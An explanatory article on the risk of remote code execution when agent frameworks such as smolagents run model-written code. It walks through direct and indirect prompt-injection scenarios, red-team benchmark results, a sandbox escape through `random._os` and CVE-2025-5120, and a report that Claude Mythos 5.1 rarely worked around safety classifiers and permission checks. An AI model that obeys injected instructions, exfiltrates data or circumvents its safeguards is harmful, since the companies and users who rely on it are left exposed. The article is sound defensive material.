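# Blind Execution of Model-Written Code in Agent Applications and the Risk of Remote Code Execution

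## Agents that act by writing and running code

Blind execution means automatically running code that a language model has just written, without review or any boundary that would contain a harmful program. It occurs in agent applications, which send requests to a language model and act on the text it returns. The main danger is remote code execution (RCE), an outsider's ability to run programs of their choosing on someone else's machine. If the application runs whatever code the model writes, anyone who can influence the text the model reads has some influence over what the machine does.

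A language model by itself only produces text, so developers who want it to look up an order or send an invoice wrap it in a program that acts on its replies. *What are agents?*, an introduction from Hugging Face, which develops the open-source agent framework smolagents, defines agents as programs in which the model's output controls the workflow, and treats agency as a matter of degree. At the low end, the model's output determines which of two branches of an if statement runs. At higher levels, it determines which function runs and with what arguments, or whether a loop repeats. At the highest level, the model writes code, which can define new tools or start other agents. An agent that works this way is called a code agent.

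### Tool calls and code actions

Suppose a company builds a sales assistant, a chat window connected to a model and to the company's order database. An employee asks which five countries had the most sales last year.

In the older and more common design, the model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with stated arguments. It usually takes the form of JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data:

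```json
{
  "name": "top_countries",
  "arguments": { "year": 2025, "count": 5 }
}
```

A developer wrote `top_countries` in advance. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, describes how the model calls such a function. The model writes the call as JSON between two special markers. The software around the model then pauses it, parses the JSON and passes the request to the application, which runs the function and returns the result to the model as further input. The model has chosen a function name and supplied two arguments. If it names a function that does not exist, or gives a word where the count should be, the application can refuse the call.

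A code agent answers the same question with a program:

```python
orders = load_orders(year=2025)
totals = {}
for order in orders:
    country = order["country"]
    totals[country] = totals.get(country, 0) + order["amount"]
ranking = sorted(totals.items(), key=lambda item: item[1], reverse=True)
print(ranking[:5])
```

The developer supplied only `load_orders`. The model wrote the rest of the program for this one question, and the application will discard the program afterwards. This approach helps when the employee asks a slightly different question, such as which five countries grew fastest, excluding those with fewer than a hundred orders. The code agent can write a new program for that question, whereas `top_countries` can't answer it and someone would have to build another tool.

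smolagents offers both designs, and Hugging Face makes the code-writing one the default. Hugging Face's *Agents*, the framework's guided tour, is candid about the trade. Tool calls are limited to functions that somebody defined in advance, but the application can validate their arguments and no arbitrary code runs. Code actions can combine tools, loop and transform results, but they are less predictable and need a secure place to run. The safety of tool calls does depend on the tools. A tool that accepts any shell command and runs it would bring the whole problem back under another name.

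### The loop, step by step

A code agent rarely stops at one program. It works in a cycle, which Hugging Face's *How do multi-step agents work?* sets out for smolagents and which looks much the same in other frameworks. For the sales assistant it goes like this:

1. **Request.** The employee's question arrives. The framework stores it in the agent's memory, a running record of the task and everything that has happened since.
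2. **Prompt.** The framework converts the memory into chat messages and sends them to the model. At the head stands the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describes the available functions and the format in which the model should write its code.
3. **Generated program.** The model replies, typically with some reasoning in prose and then a program like the one above, set between agreed markers.
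4. **Extraction.** A parser finds the markers and cuts out what lies between them. The program is now a string, a few hundred characters held in a variable.
5. **Execution.** A component called the executor runs the string as code. `load_orders` queries the database, the loop adds up the amounts, and the last line prints five countries with their totals.
6. **Output.** The framework captures whatever the program printed, or the error message if it crashed, and adds that to the memory.
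7. **Next step.** The framework sends the longer memory back to the model. The model may write a second program, perhaps to fix a mistake in the first. If it has what it needs, it writes a very short program that passes the answer to `final_answer`, a function that the framework provides for ending the run.

The guided tour includes the log of a real run of this kind, in which the agent had to name the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face's site. The first program called a tool and stored the result on one line, then printed it on the next. The second program was one line that passed the printed name to `final_answer`. If the agent never calls `final_answer`, smolagents stops it at a maximum number of steps.

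Between extraction and execution, nothing in the basic cycle calls for a person to look at the program. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security consultancy NCC Group, recalls a first reaction to exactly this gap: letting a model write code and running it unreviewed sounded risky. (Williams went on to build several such systems and found them useful.)

### What exec and eval do

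Most scripting languages have a built-in function that runs a string as code. Python has two, `eval` and `exec`. `eval` evaluates a string containing a single expression, such as `3 * 7`, and returns its value, while `exec` runs a string containing a series of statements. Real Python's *Python's exec()* explains that both exist for code that a program reads or assembles while it is running. The simplest executor for a code agent is one call to `exec`. Security engineers use the term "sink" for a point where a program interprets text as code.

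A sink is dangerous mostly because of where the new code runs. An operating system grants permissions to a whole process, meaning a running program, regardless of who wrote each line of its code. The process behind the sales assistant runs under a certain user account and can read certain files and connect to certain machines. It also holds the database password, and probably the key for the model provider's paid service, in its memory or settings. `exec` runs the new code inside this same process, with all of its access, rather than in a new process with fewer rights. *Dynamic code*, from the documentation of the programmable camera maker OpenMV, warns that input that reaches these functions can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device. A program that should only add up orders could, without bypassing any protection, read the customer list and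 send it to a server abroad.

Python's documentation did not warn about the risks of `eval` and `exec` until 2024. DanielRuf (2024) requested a warning in May, in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf*, after reading an article on code injection caused by generative AI. Schubert, Ruf and colleagues (2024) supplied the text in October, in *Add warning regarding the unsafe usage of eval and exec*, warning that the functions execute arbitrary code and that calling them with user-supplied input may create vulnerabilities.

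The weakness is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-95*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, calls it eval injection and now marks it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology. According to MITRE, injected code can read restricted files and gain privileges that the attacker lacks, and often leaves no log of what it did. In one of the entry's examples, a short script uses `eval` to turn a typed list of numbers into a Python list. Splitting the text at the commas and converting each piece to an integer gives the same result without letting any input run as code. MITRE recommends rewriting programs in this way so that they do not need `eval`. This works well for traditional programs, which used `eval` as a shortcut, but a code agent cannot follow the advice because its purpose is to run code that a model has just written. By default, smolagents runs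 that code in its own restricted interpreter instead of plain `exec`.

### Blind execution and reviewed code

Developers now routinely ship code that a model wrote, which is different from having an agent run code it has just written. A developer who asks a model for a `top_countries` function can read it, run it on last year's orders, notice that it counts refunds as sales, and fix it before any employee sees the assistant. The model and even the program text may be identical in both practices, but the order of events differs. Shipped code is finished before an outsider's text arrives, so it can only process that text as data. A code agent receives the text before it writes the program, so the text can influence what the program does. Attackers exploit that order through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions.

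Execution counts as blind when code runs with neither review nor containment. An application that runs unreviewed programs in an isolated environment, such as a separate virtual machine with no passwords in it, is not executing them blindly, because a harmful program can do much less damage there. Execution is also not blind when a competent person reviews and approves each program before it runs, but this is hardly practical for a chat assistant that answers hundreds of questions a day.

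Review also catches ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than attacks. *The smolagents version* (Imankulov, 2026) describes a code agent that collected technology news from two websites. Over five steps it fetched the pages, picked out 13 items, tagged them and checked its own output, then reported success. But it had tagged an article on fixing a laptop that reboots randomly as machine learning, because the program searched titles for fragments such as "ml", which appears in "randomly". The program had also guessed at the structure of one site, and its search for tags and discussion links there found nothing. Imankulov ran the agent in a remote virtual machine, and the stakes were trivial. A developer who tested the same filter on a dozen headlines would probably have spotted the tagging fault.

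### Why frameworks adopted code actions

Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* gives four reasons for building agents that act by writing and running code, but it also calls running generated code in the developer's own environment "inherently risky".

The first reason to write actions as code rather than JSON is composability. Code can nest one action inside another, or define a set of actions once as a function and reuse it, which a list of JSON requests cannot easily do. The second reason is object handling. An action can return an image or a table with a million rows, which code can keep in a variable, as with `orders` above, but JSON has no obvious place to put it. The third is generality, since a programming language can express anything a computer can do. Finally, models have already been trained on a great deal of good code, which prepares them to write actions this way.

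The third reason is the best argument for code actions, but it also explains the risk, because a language general enough for every question a sales team might ask can also be used for theft.

Williams describes an agent in a test system that had scanned another machine, found eleven network services running on it, and needed to look up each one in a database of known weaknesses. With tool calls, this could have taken eleven rounds, in each of which the model writes a request, waits, and reads the reply. The agent instead wrote a loop of a few lines that made all the lookups and printed the results together. Fewer rounds cost less and take less time, and in Williams's experience they also make an agent less likely to drift from its goal over a long task.

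For its position, Hugging Face cites *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), usually known as the CodeAct paper. The paper compared three formats in which a model can state its actions: Python code, JSON, and plain text in a fixed pattern. It tested seventeen models, all from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still worth knowing.

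In the first experiment, each task came from an existing benchmark called API-Bank and needed exactly one tool call. Loops and variables couldn't help, so any advantage for code would come from the models' familiarity with it. Most models did about as well with code as with the other formats, or better, and the benefit was clearer among open-source models. Proprietary models did fairly well with JSON, which Wang and colleagues suggested might be due to special training. These results give modest support to the argument from training data, and they suggest that developers can close the familiarity gap by training models on tool calls.

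For the second experiment Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically require several calls to several tools, in areas such as travel planning and finance. The models received no worked examples and had at most ten turns. Here code had room to show its strengths:

| Format of action | Tasks solved by GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 74.4% | 5.5 |
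| Plain text | 53.7% | 7.7 |
| JSON | 52.4% | 7.6 |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. That count slightly overstates its advantage because it includes ties, one of them for a model that solved no task in any format. Among the nine proprietary models, which could solve some of the tasks, code had the highest success rate for seven. The paper reports that code took up to 30% fewer actions. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, gives "30% fewer steps" without the "up to", which presents an upper limit as a typical result.

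CodeAct ran its programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In its closing statement on societal impact, the paper raises the possibility that an agent might break out of the sandbox and carry out cyberattacks. It describes this as a worst-case scenario of the kind found in science fiction and calls for better safety mechanisms.

### The turn to code in 2025

In late 2025, cost became a second reason to use code actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, in November 2024. It caught on quickly, and some agents ended up with hundreds or thousands of tools. The model has to read a description of each tool, and customers pay for that text by the token, a unit of roughly a word or part of a word.

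*Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, identifies two ways agents waste tokens. Most applications load every tool description before the model sees the request, and every intermediate result passes through the model. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from a file store into a customer database, the model has to read the transcript and write it out again, which could add some 50,000 tokens. Anthropic proposed presenting the tools as code files. The agent opens only the files it needs and writes a program that moves the data directly. The program can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and show the model only five. In Anthropic's example, token usage falls by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000.

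Varda and Pai had reached the same design at Cloudflare that September, and Cloudflare's documentation credits CodeAct as the inspiration. They turn the tools into a programming interface and give the model a single tool, which runs code. They too cite training data as the reason, since models have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They report that agents handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way, but they publish no measurements. In *Code Mode*, a 2026 follow-up, Carey reports that describing each of the more than 2,500 operations in Cloudflare's entire interface as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, against about 1,000 for two tools that accept code.

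The savings of 98.7% and 99.9% are at the favourable end because they come from a chosen example and a very large interface. Other groups measured smaller savings. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks, with larger savings as the number of tools grows. AIMultiple, an analyst firm, found that total tokens fell by 77.4% on web-browsing tools. In that test, the tokens the model wrote more than doubled, from 4,345 to 9,585, as expected if it was writing programs. Providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads, so the bill probably fell by less than 77.4%. The saving looks real, and its size depends heavily on how many tools there are and how much data moves between them.

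None of this depends on blind execution. Anthropic states that generated code needs a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring, and that the effort of running one should be weighed against the savings. Cloudflare starts a fresh isolated environment for each program, with no general internet access, and discards it afterwards. Anthropic also suggests that agents save working programs as functions for later use. A commentary on that post, also titled *Code execution with MCP* (2025), questions why these functions must run as soon as the model writes them. They could be reviewed first, and the agent could then use the approved ones freely within set limits. For the sales assistant, a person would read the country-ranking function once, and every later question about the ranking would run that same tested function.

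## How untrusted text becomes a running command

Prompt injection works on a code agent because the model reads outside text before it writes the program. Security engineers trace such problems from a source, where outside text enters an application, to a sink, which here is the function that runs code. In the eval injection that MITRE catalogues, the program passes what someone types into a form directly to `eval`. In a code agent, the path runs through the model, which reads the outside text and generates the code that the executor runs.

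*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces similar paths through web applications, where a model's output may end up in a database query or a request to another server. It concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself. Sometimes the model becomes a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them.

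*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) points out that an attacker can write a single line of ordinary language and needs little knowledge of computer security. Many different wordings can lead a model to write the same program, so a filter that searches incoming messages for dangerous function names may miss the attack.

### The conditions for an attack

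An outsider can profit from running commands through a code agent only if all of these hold:

- The attacker can place text in the model's input.
- The model complies and writes the program that the attacker wants.
- That program reaches a sink, so the application runs it.
- The process that runs it holds something worth taking, such as data, passwords or a network connection.

The attack works only if an outsider can place text in the agent's input. An analyst who runs an agent alone, on files they made by hand, is not exposed to it. This isolation is hard to maintain because people mostly want agents to read emails, web pages and other people's documents.

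If the model refuses to write the harmful program, that attempt fails. The next attempt may succeed, because training only makes the model more likely to refuse, and the application does not enforce refusal.

If the model's output never reaches a sink, the attacker can still corrupt the answer but cannot run a program. A sales assistant limited to `top_countries` might request the wrong year or add a false sentence to its reply, but it cannot open the host's files. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that an injected model achieves nothing if the layer that carries out its actions blocks them, and that even a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if that layer allows everything.

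A hostile program can steal little from a process that holds nothing of value, although it can still waste processor time. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that broad access to files, networks and internal systems turns one bad line of code into a breach of the whole system. Liu and colleagues rate an application's vulnerability as more severe if the injected program can contact an outside server, and most severe if it can also download and start a backdoor that gives the attacker lasting control.

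Developers control whether generated code reaches a sink and what the surrounding process can touch, but they have much less control over whether the model complies. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* includes a demonstration that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The company's security testers replaced the model behind the analytics library PandasAI with a stand-in that always returned hostile code. When they asked a harmless question about which five countries had the most sales, the code ran on the machine because nothing after the model stopped it. NVIDIA advises treating generated code with the same caution as anything a user types.

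### Direct injection: a hostile user

Suppose the company opens its sales assistant to the shops that resell its products. A dishonest reseller asks for the top five countries and adds, as if it were part of the job, that the program should print the application's settings.

The model writes a program that loads the orders and ranks the countries, with a few extra lines that read the settings. The executor runs the whole program, which prints five countries and the database password. The model writes its answer from that output, and the reseller reads the password in the chat window.

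The reseller did not type any code or bypass a login. The attack requires access to the chat, however, so a company might reasonably limit the assistant to its own staff.

### Indirect injection: a hostile cell

Now suppose only trusted employees can use the assistant. One of them uploads a spreadsheet of orders from a distributor and asks for the top five countries. Someone has written a note in the comments column of the third row, addressed to any model that might process the file.

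The agent's first program opens the spreadsheet and prints a few rows, because the model needs to see the column names. The framework adds those rows to the memory and sends everything back to the model. The note is now in the same input as the employee's question. If the model treats the note as an instruction, the next program ranks the countries and also sends the customer list to a server that the attacker controls. The employee receives a correct ranking and has no reason to investigate.

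The note reached the model only because a program printed it. If the program had added up the amounts and printed only the five totals, the model would not have seen the comments column. The designs from Anthropic and Cloudflare keep bulk data out of the model's input to save money, which also reduces the model's exposure to such notes. Some exposure remains because an agent often has to look at unfamiliar data before it can write code to process it.

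*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as involving an honest user, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults for a legitimate reason. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text influences what the agent does. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent during the attack. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs somewhere to put content that the agent will read, such as a web page, email, document or database record.

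The attack therefore counts as remote even when only logged-in users can talk to the agent, because outsiders may have written the files those users ask about. The author of the spreadsheet note may have typed it weeks earlier in another country, into a comment field on the distributor's order form, without knowing which company would open the file. The survey cites a real case in which hostile text in project files led GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to run shell commands during routine work.

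The two attacks also differ in how the stolen data gets out. The reseller, who attacks through the chat, can read it on the screen. Whoever wrote the note in the spreadsheet can't see the screen, so the program has to send the data somewhere. Blocking outgoing connections would therefore stop only the spreadsheet theft, and it wouldn't stop either program from deleting files.

### Whether a well-trained model refuses

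Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions hidden in documents. If this training always worked, the later steps that turn the model's output into a running command would not matter.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this hope and is now mainly of historical interest. It gave 19 code agents 4,050 requests to run risky code, drawn from 25 scenarios such as deleting a system file or encrypting passwords badly. The requests were openly risky and nobody hijacked an honest user's task, so the test measured the agents' willingness to run risky code more than their resistance to trickery. Agents refused dangerous operations on the operating system more often than merely buggy code. They refused less often when the request described the operation in plain language than when it contained the code itself. Safety warnings in the prompt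 helped somewhat, but the risky requests still succeeded at a high rate.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) added attackers to the same 25 scenarios and tested six models on two open-source code agents. OpenInterpreter, which ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, gives generated code direct access to the terminal and relies on the model to refuse. OpenCodeInterpreter, which ran three small open models and, for comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo, checks programs for forbidden operations and runs them in a sandbox. The study ran 57,000 tests, counting three wordings of each request.

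The attacks took four forms. In direct injection, Ba and colleagues wrapped the harmful request in simple, insistent wording. In indirect injection, they tampered with what came back from the agent's tools or executor. In memory poisoning, they forged an earlier conversation in which the agent had obeyed such requests and received praise. In the backdoor attack, they hid a rule in the system prompt that a code word would trigger. For requests in ordinary language, the averages were:

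| Attack | Succeeded | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 73.3% | 12.5% |
| Indirect injection | 71.8% | 12.4% |
| Direct injection | 59.4% | 14.0% |
| Backdoor in the system prompt | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| All four | 56.3% | 11.3% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that agents trust tool outputs more than users' messages, but the figure for indirect injection is weaker evidence than it looks. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the test replaced the model's program with a hostile one just before execution. The model had no chance to refuse, so the 76.5% success rate measures only the checks that come after the model. On OpenInterpreter, the hostile text arrived in the results of an earlier step, and the model had to write the harmful program itself, which is much closer to the spreadsheet case. These attacks succeeded 65.5% of the time, practically the same as the 64.7% for direct injection, and both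 rates are bad. GPT-5-mini did best overall, refusing 22.5% of attacks, while 48.0% succeeded.

The most useful finding in CIBER is that agents resist explicit dangers better than implicit ones. For each scenario, Ba and colleagues subtracted the attack success rate from the refusal rate. The result was positive for openly destructive operations, such as deleting system files, which look dangerous in any context. It was far below zero for operations that look normal and do harm only in certain contexts, such as reading a sensitive file, and it was also negative for technical faults such as weak encryption. The sales assistant is therefore vulnerable to the theft of its customer list, which involves only reading a file and making a web request, both routine in legitimate programs.

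Attacks that described a program step by step succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks containing the program itself. None of these percentages is a rate of remote code execution, because some of the 25 scenarios, such as a missing default branch in a conditional, are poor programming that doesn't directly help an attacker.

The models in CIBER are also old or small, and stronger ones resist better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios, 15 of them with coding agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5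 Pro. Contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger.

Later results follow the same pattern, with some large exceptions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection. But *AutoRedClaw* (2026), published in October, found that ordinary indirect injections succeeded in 7 of 30 cases (23.3%) against the coding agent Codex and 5 of 30 (16.7%) against Claude Code. These samples are too small to rank the two products, but they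 do show that the problem persists.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. One success may be enough, since later failures don't undo the theft of a password.

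Independence is a strong assumption, and measurements do not bear it out. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used attacks it classed as very strong. They can be set against the formula, starting from the same rate for a single attempt:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
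|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula does fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, probably because an average hides differences between targets. Suppose attempts always fail against half of all targets and succeed one time in ten against the other half. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts near-certain success within a hundred attempts, but every attempt against half the targets will still fail. An attacker also learns less from sending the same text to the same model many times than from sending different texts, since the replies tend to be similar.

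The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, because people learn from attempts that nearly worked. Throughout Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. But that total combines many people, models and scenarios, so it cannot show how well one agent would resist one patient attacker.

An attack's chance of success can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A developer who wants to rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions would need to test the particular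 agent with its own tools and documents.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how the hostile text reaches the agent. If a reseller sends 500 strange messages, the company can notice and close the account. If an attacker puts a hostile note on a public web page, or in a spreadsheet that hundreds of companies receive, every agent that reads it is another attempt, and each company sees only a few of those attempts.

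### Damage without an attacker

Blind execution is unsafe even without an attacker. For example, an employee asks the sales assistant to remove duplicate orders from a spreadsheet before ranking the countries. The model writes a program that treats two orders as duplicates if the customer and the amount match, so it deletes legitimate repeat purchases. The program then saves the result over the original file, and the company loses a year of records.

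Code written for a legitimate request passes through the same sink, with the same rights, as hostile code. Refusal training offers little help, because the request is legitimate and the code looks ordinary. Rashidi's survey cites a measurement in which agents took harmless-looking actions outside what the user had asked for at rates of up to 17.1%, though such actions aren't necessarily destructive. It also cites a review of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often face a choice between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

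Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases, and in very rare cases started further agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

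### Real and invented execution

A tester can mistakenly believe that a chatbot ran a system command. Language models are trained on many transcripts of terminal sessions and can imitate them convincingly, so the chatbot may return a plausible but fictitious user name or list of files without running anything.

*Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications*, an article by security researcher Abraham Kang in Cyber Defense Magazine, describes a vulnerability report based on this mistake. The report included a screenshot of what looked like command output. When Kang repeated the request, the model produced similar output but warned that it could not really run commands. The warnings disappeared when he first told the model to leave them out and show idealised output. Some people who send such reports are inexperienced, and others hope for a reward, which can exceed $10,000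 for a genuine finding of this kind.

A tester can check whether the application really runs commands by asking for one that only waits 20 seconds. In Kang's case the answer came back in the usual five or six seconds, so the 20-second wait never happened. The company that receives the report should run this test itself, because the person reporting could fake the delay by slowing down the network connection. Kang also advises against relying on a signal sent to an outside address, since a dishonest reporter can forge where it came from. The company can settle much of the question by reading its own source code, because if the path from the chat window never reaches a function such as `exec`, the output was probably invented.

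To test, without the source code, whether an application runs code, Liu and colleagues give it three tasks that a model should find very hard to do by prediction alone. It must compute the hash of a random string (a long fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes), decode a text in an unusual format, and do a difficult calculation. If the application gets at least two right, the tester tries harmless system commands and then checks whether the application can contact the tester's own server. The method dates from 2024, and a current model may manage the calculation and the decoding by reasoning alone, so the hash of a fresh random string is better evidence that the application ran code.

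A correct hash shows only that code ran somewhere. It may have run in an empty, isolated environment, in which case the application is working as its developers intended. To learn what the code could reach, a tester has to inspect the machine. Guo and colleagues checked the container after each risky request, for instance to see whether the targeted file was gone. Ba and colleagues compared files with their earlier versions and listed the running programs. They recorded a successful attack whenever the machine had changed, even if the agent's reply was a refusal, because an agent can say it was unable to do something that its program has already done.

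## What smolagents runs by default

A developer who creates a code agent in smolagents and leaves its settings alone gets one that runs the model's programs on the developer's own machine, without asking anyone first. The sales assistant would need only two lines:

```python
agent = CodeAgent(tools=[load_orders], model=model)
agent.run("Which five countries had the most sales last year?")
```

When the developer does not choose where generated code will run, smolagents runs it in LocalPythonExecutor, a restricted interpreter that runs inside the host process and is meant to block dangerous operations.

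The smolagents default is much better than plain `exec` because it raises an error if a program tries to import `os`, a Python module that can run system commands. This stops many badly written programs and simple attacks. But it still counts as blind execution, because nobody reviews the generated code, the code shares a process with the database password, and Hugging Face now warns that a program can get around the restrictions.

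### How LocalPythonExecutor runs a program

Python normally compiles a program and then runs the compiled version. LocalPythonExecutor uses Python's parser to turn the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of the operations it contains, and then works through the tree itself. Take a line that adds an order to a running total, `total = total + order["amount"]`. Its tree looks roughly like this:

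```text
Assign
├─ target: the name "total"
└─ value: Add
   ├─ the name "total"
   └─ Look up an item
      ├─ in: the name "order"
      └─ key: "amount"
```

The executor starts at the top of the syntax tree. It must compute a value before it can assign one, so it moves down to the addition and then to the two operands. It looks up `total` and `order` in its stored variables, fetches the order's amount, adds the two numbers and stores the result. Each kind of node has its own handler, written by the smolagents developers. Hugging Face explains that the executor raises an error if a program contains a kind of operation that has no handler, so at this level the design is an allowlist.

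A call to `load_orders` is also a node. The executor looks up the name among the functions the developer supplied and calls the matching function. `load_orders` then runs as ordinary Python, so it can import a database driver, read the password and open a connection. LocalPythonExecutor checks the program the model wrote, but not the code inside the developer's functions. The generated program can therefore get the orders without having unrestricted access to the database.

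Import statements get a check of their own. By default, as Williams lists them, a program may import only eleven modules:

- `math`, `statistics` and `random`, for calculation
- `re` and `unicodedata`, for text
- `datetime` and `time`
- `collections`, `itertools` and `queue`, for organising data
- `stat`, for interpreting codes that describe a file's type and permissions

None of them is meant for opening files or connecting to a network. The executor also leaves out some of Python's built-in functions, including `eval` and `exec`, which would otherwise let a program run a string as code outside the tree.

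An allowlist of modules has a gap, however, because a Python module keeps references to the modules it has imported. `random` imports `os` and stores it under the name `_os`, so a program could reach `os` through `random` without importing it. The maintainers responded by checking values as well as names. According to Hugging Face's announcement, the executor inspects every value that an evaluation returns. It allows ordinary data such as numbers, strings and lists, and raises an error for modules and functions known to be dangerous, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs. This check is a blocklist, so it can only catch the modules and functions that someone has listed.

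NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes an escape from the executor in version 1.14.0. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120*, an entry in a security vendor's database, the check examined the final result of an expression and missed operations inside it. The maintainers have since replaced that check with one on individual functions. Version 1.21.0 then blocked direct calls to "dunder" methods, which have double underscores around their names and expose the internal workings of Python objects.

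The last group of checks limits how much a program can do. Comments in a wrapper for the executor on Hugging Face list caps of 10 million operations and one million `while` loop iterations, with no time limit in the wrapped version. By version 1.25.0 there was also a time limit, which defaults to 30 seconds and which the developer can change or remove, according to that version's reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*. The same page lists a maximum of 50,000 characters of printed output.

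These limits protect the host from a program that never finishes, and they leave plenty of room for legitimate work. The loop in the sales assistant's ranking program evaluates about fifteen nodes for each order, so it could process several hundred thousand orders before reaching the cap. The limits don't prevent theft, because copying a customer list to another server takes only a few operations and perhaps a second.

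When a check fails, the program stops and the error message goes into the agent's memory like any other output. For a forbidden import, the message lists the modules the program may use. This helps a model correct a mistake on its next step, but it is just as useful to a model following an attacker's instructions.

### What authorising an import permits

Eleven modules do not go very far. Models have seen a great deal of code that handles tables with pandas, a popular data-analysis library, and a sales assistant that keeps failing at `import pandas` will soon send its developer to a setting called `additional_authorized_imports`:

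```python
agent = CodeAgent(
    tools=[load_orders],
    model=model,
    additional_authorized_imports=["pandas"],
)
```

Adding pandas to the allowlist permits hundreds of functions, and reading and writing files is a large part of what pandas is for. If a generated program uses pandas to save a table, the executor evaluates a call to a permitted function. pandas then writes the file as ordinary Python, with all the rights of the host process. The call also uses very little of the operation cap, however much work pandas does.

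Hugging Face illustrates the problem with Pillow, an image library. A program with permission to use Pillow could fill a disk by saving thousands of images, and the executor would raise no error. The sample program saves 10,000, only a hundredth of the cap on loops. (As printed, it lacks the letter that would make Python put a new number in each file name, so it would really overwrite one small image 10,000 times. That is an easy slip to make, and an easy one to miss.)

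Authorising a package also authorises most of its submodules. In version 1.13.0, the maintainers chose to let permission to import `numpy`, a library for numerical work, cover all its submodules, such as `numpy.random`, except those that a blocklist catches. They considered it safer to require developers to list every submodule, but much less practical.

Williams recommends leaving the default list as it is. In Williams's view, generated code should call tools and other agents and handle logic, arithmetic and text, while anything that touches a database or the internet should go through a tool that a developer wrote with suitable limits. Most developers would hesitate before authorising `subprocess` or the web-fetching library `requests`, but pandas looks harmless because they use it every day for harmless things.

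### The NCC Group test

Williams's example of the danger came from Hugging Face's own agents course, which more than 100,000 people had joined. One lesson builds an agent that calculates cargo travel times and manages a second agent for the web. It authorises six packages: `geopandas`, `plotly`, `shapely`, `json`, `pandas` and `numpy`. Williams suggests that the course used the setting to keep the lesson short, but the course gave no warning about it. The lesson meets two of the conditions for an attack because text from the web can reach the model and programs the model writes can reach files.

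For the test, published in July 2025, Williams gave a new agent the same six packages and no tools. The script could use either GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model. One request was to find and print source files that might be part of an agent application. Another was to create a file containing one harmless line of Python. Both requests worked, though not every time, and Williams gives no success rate.

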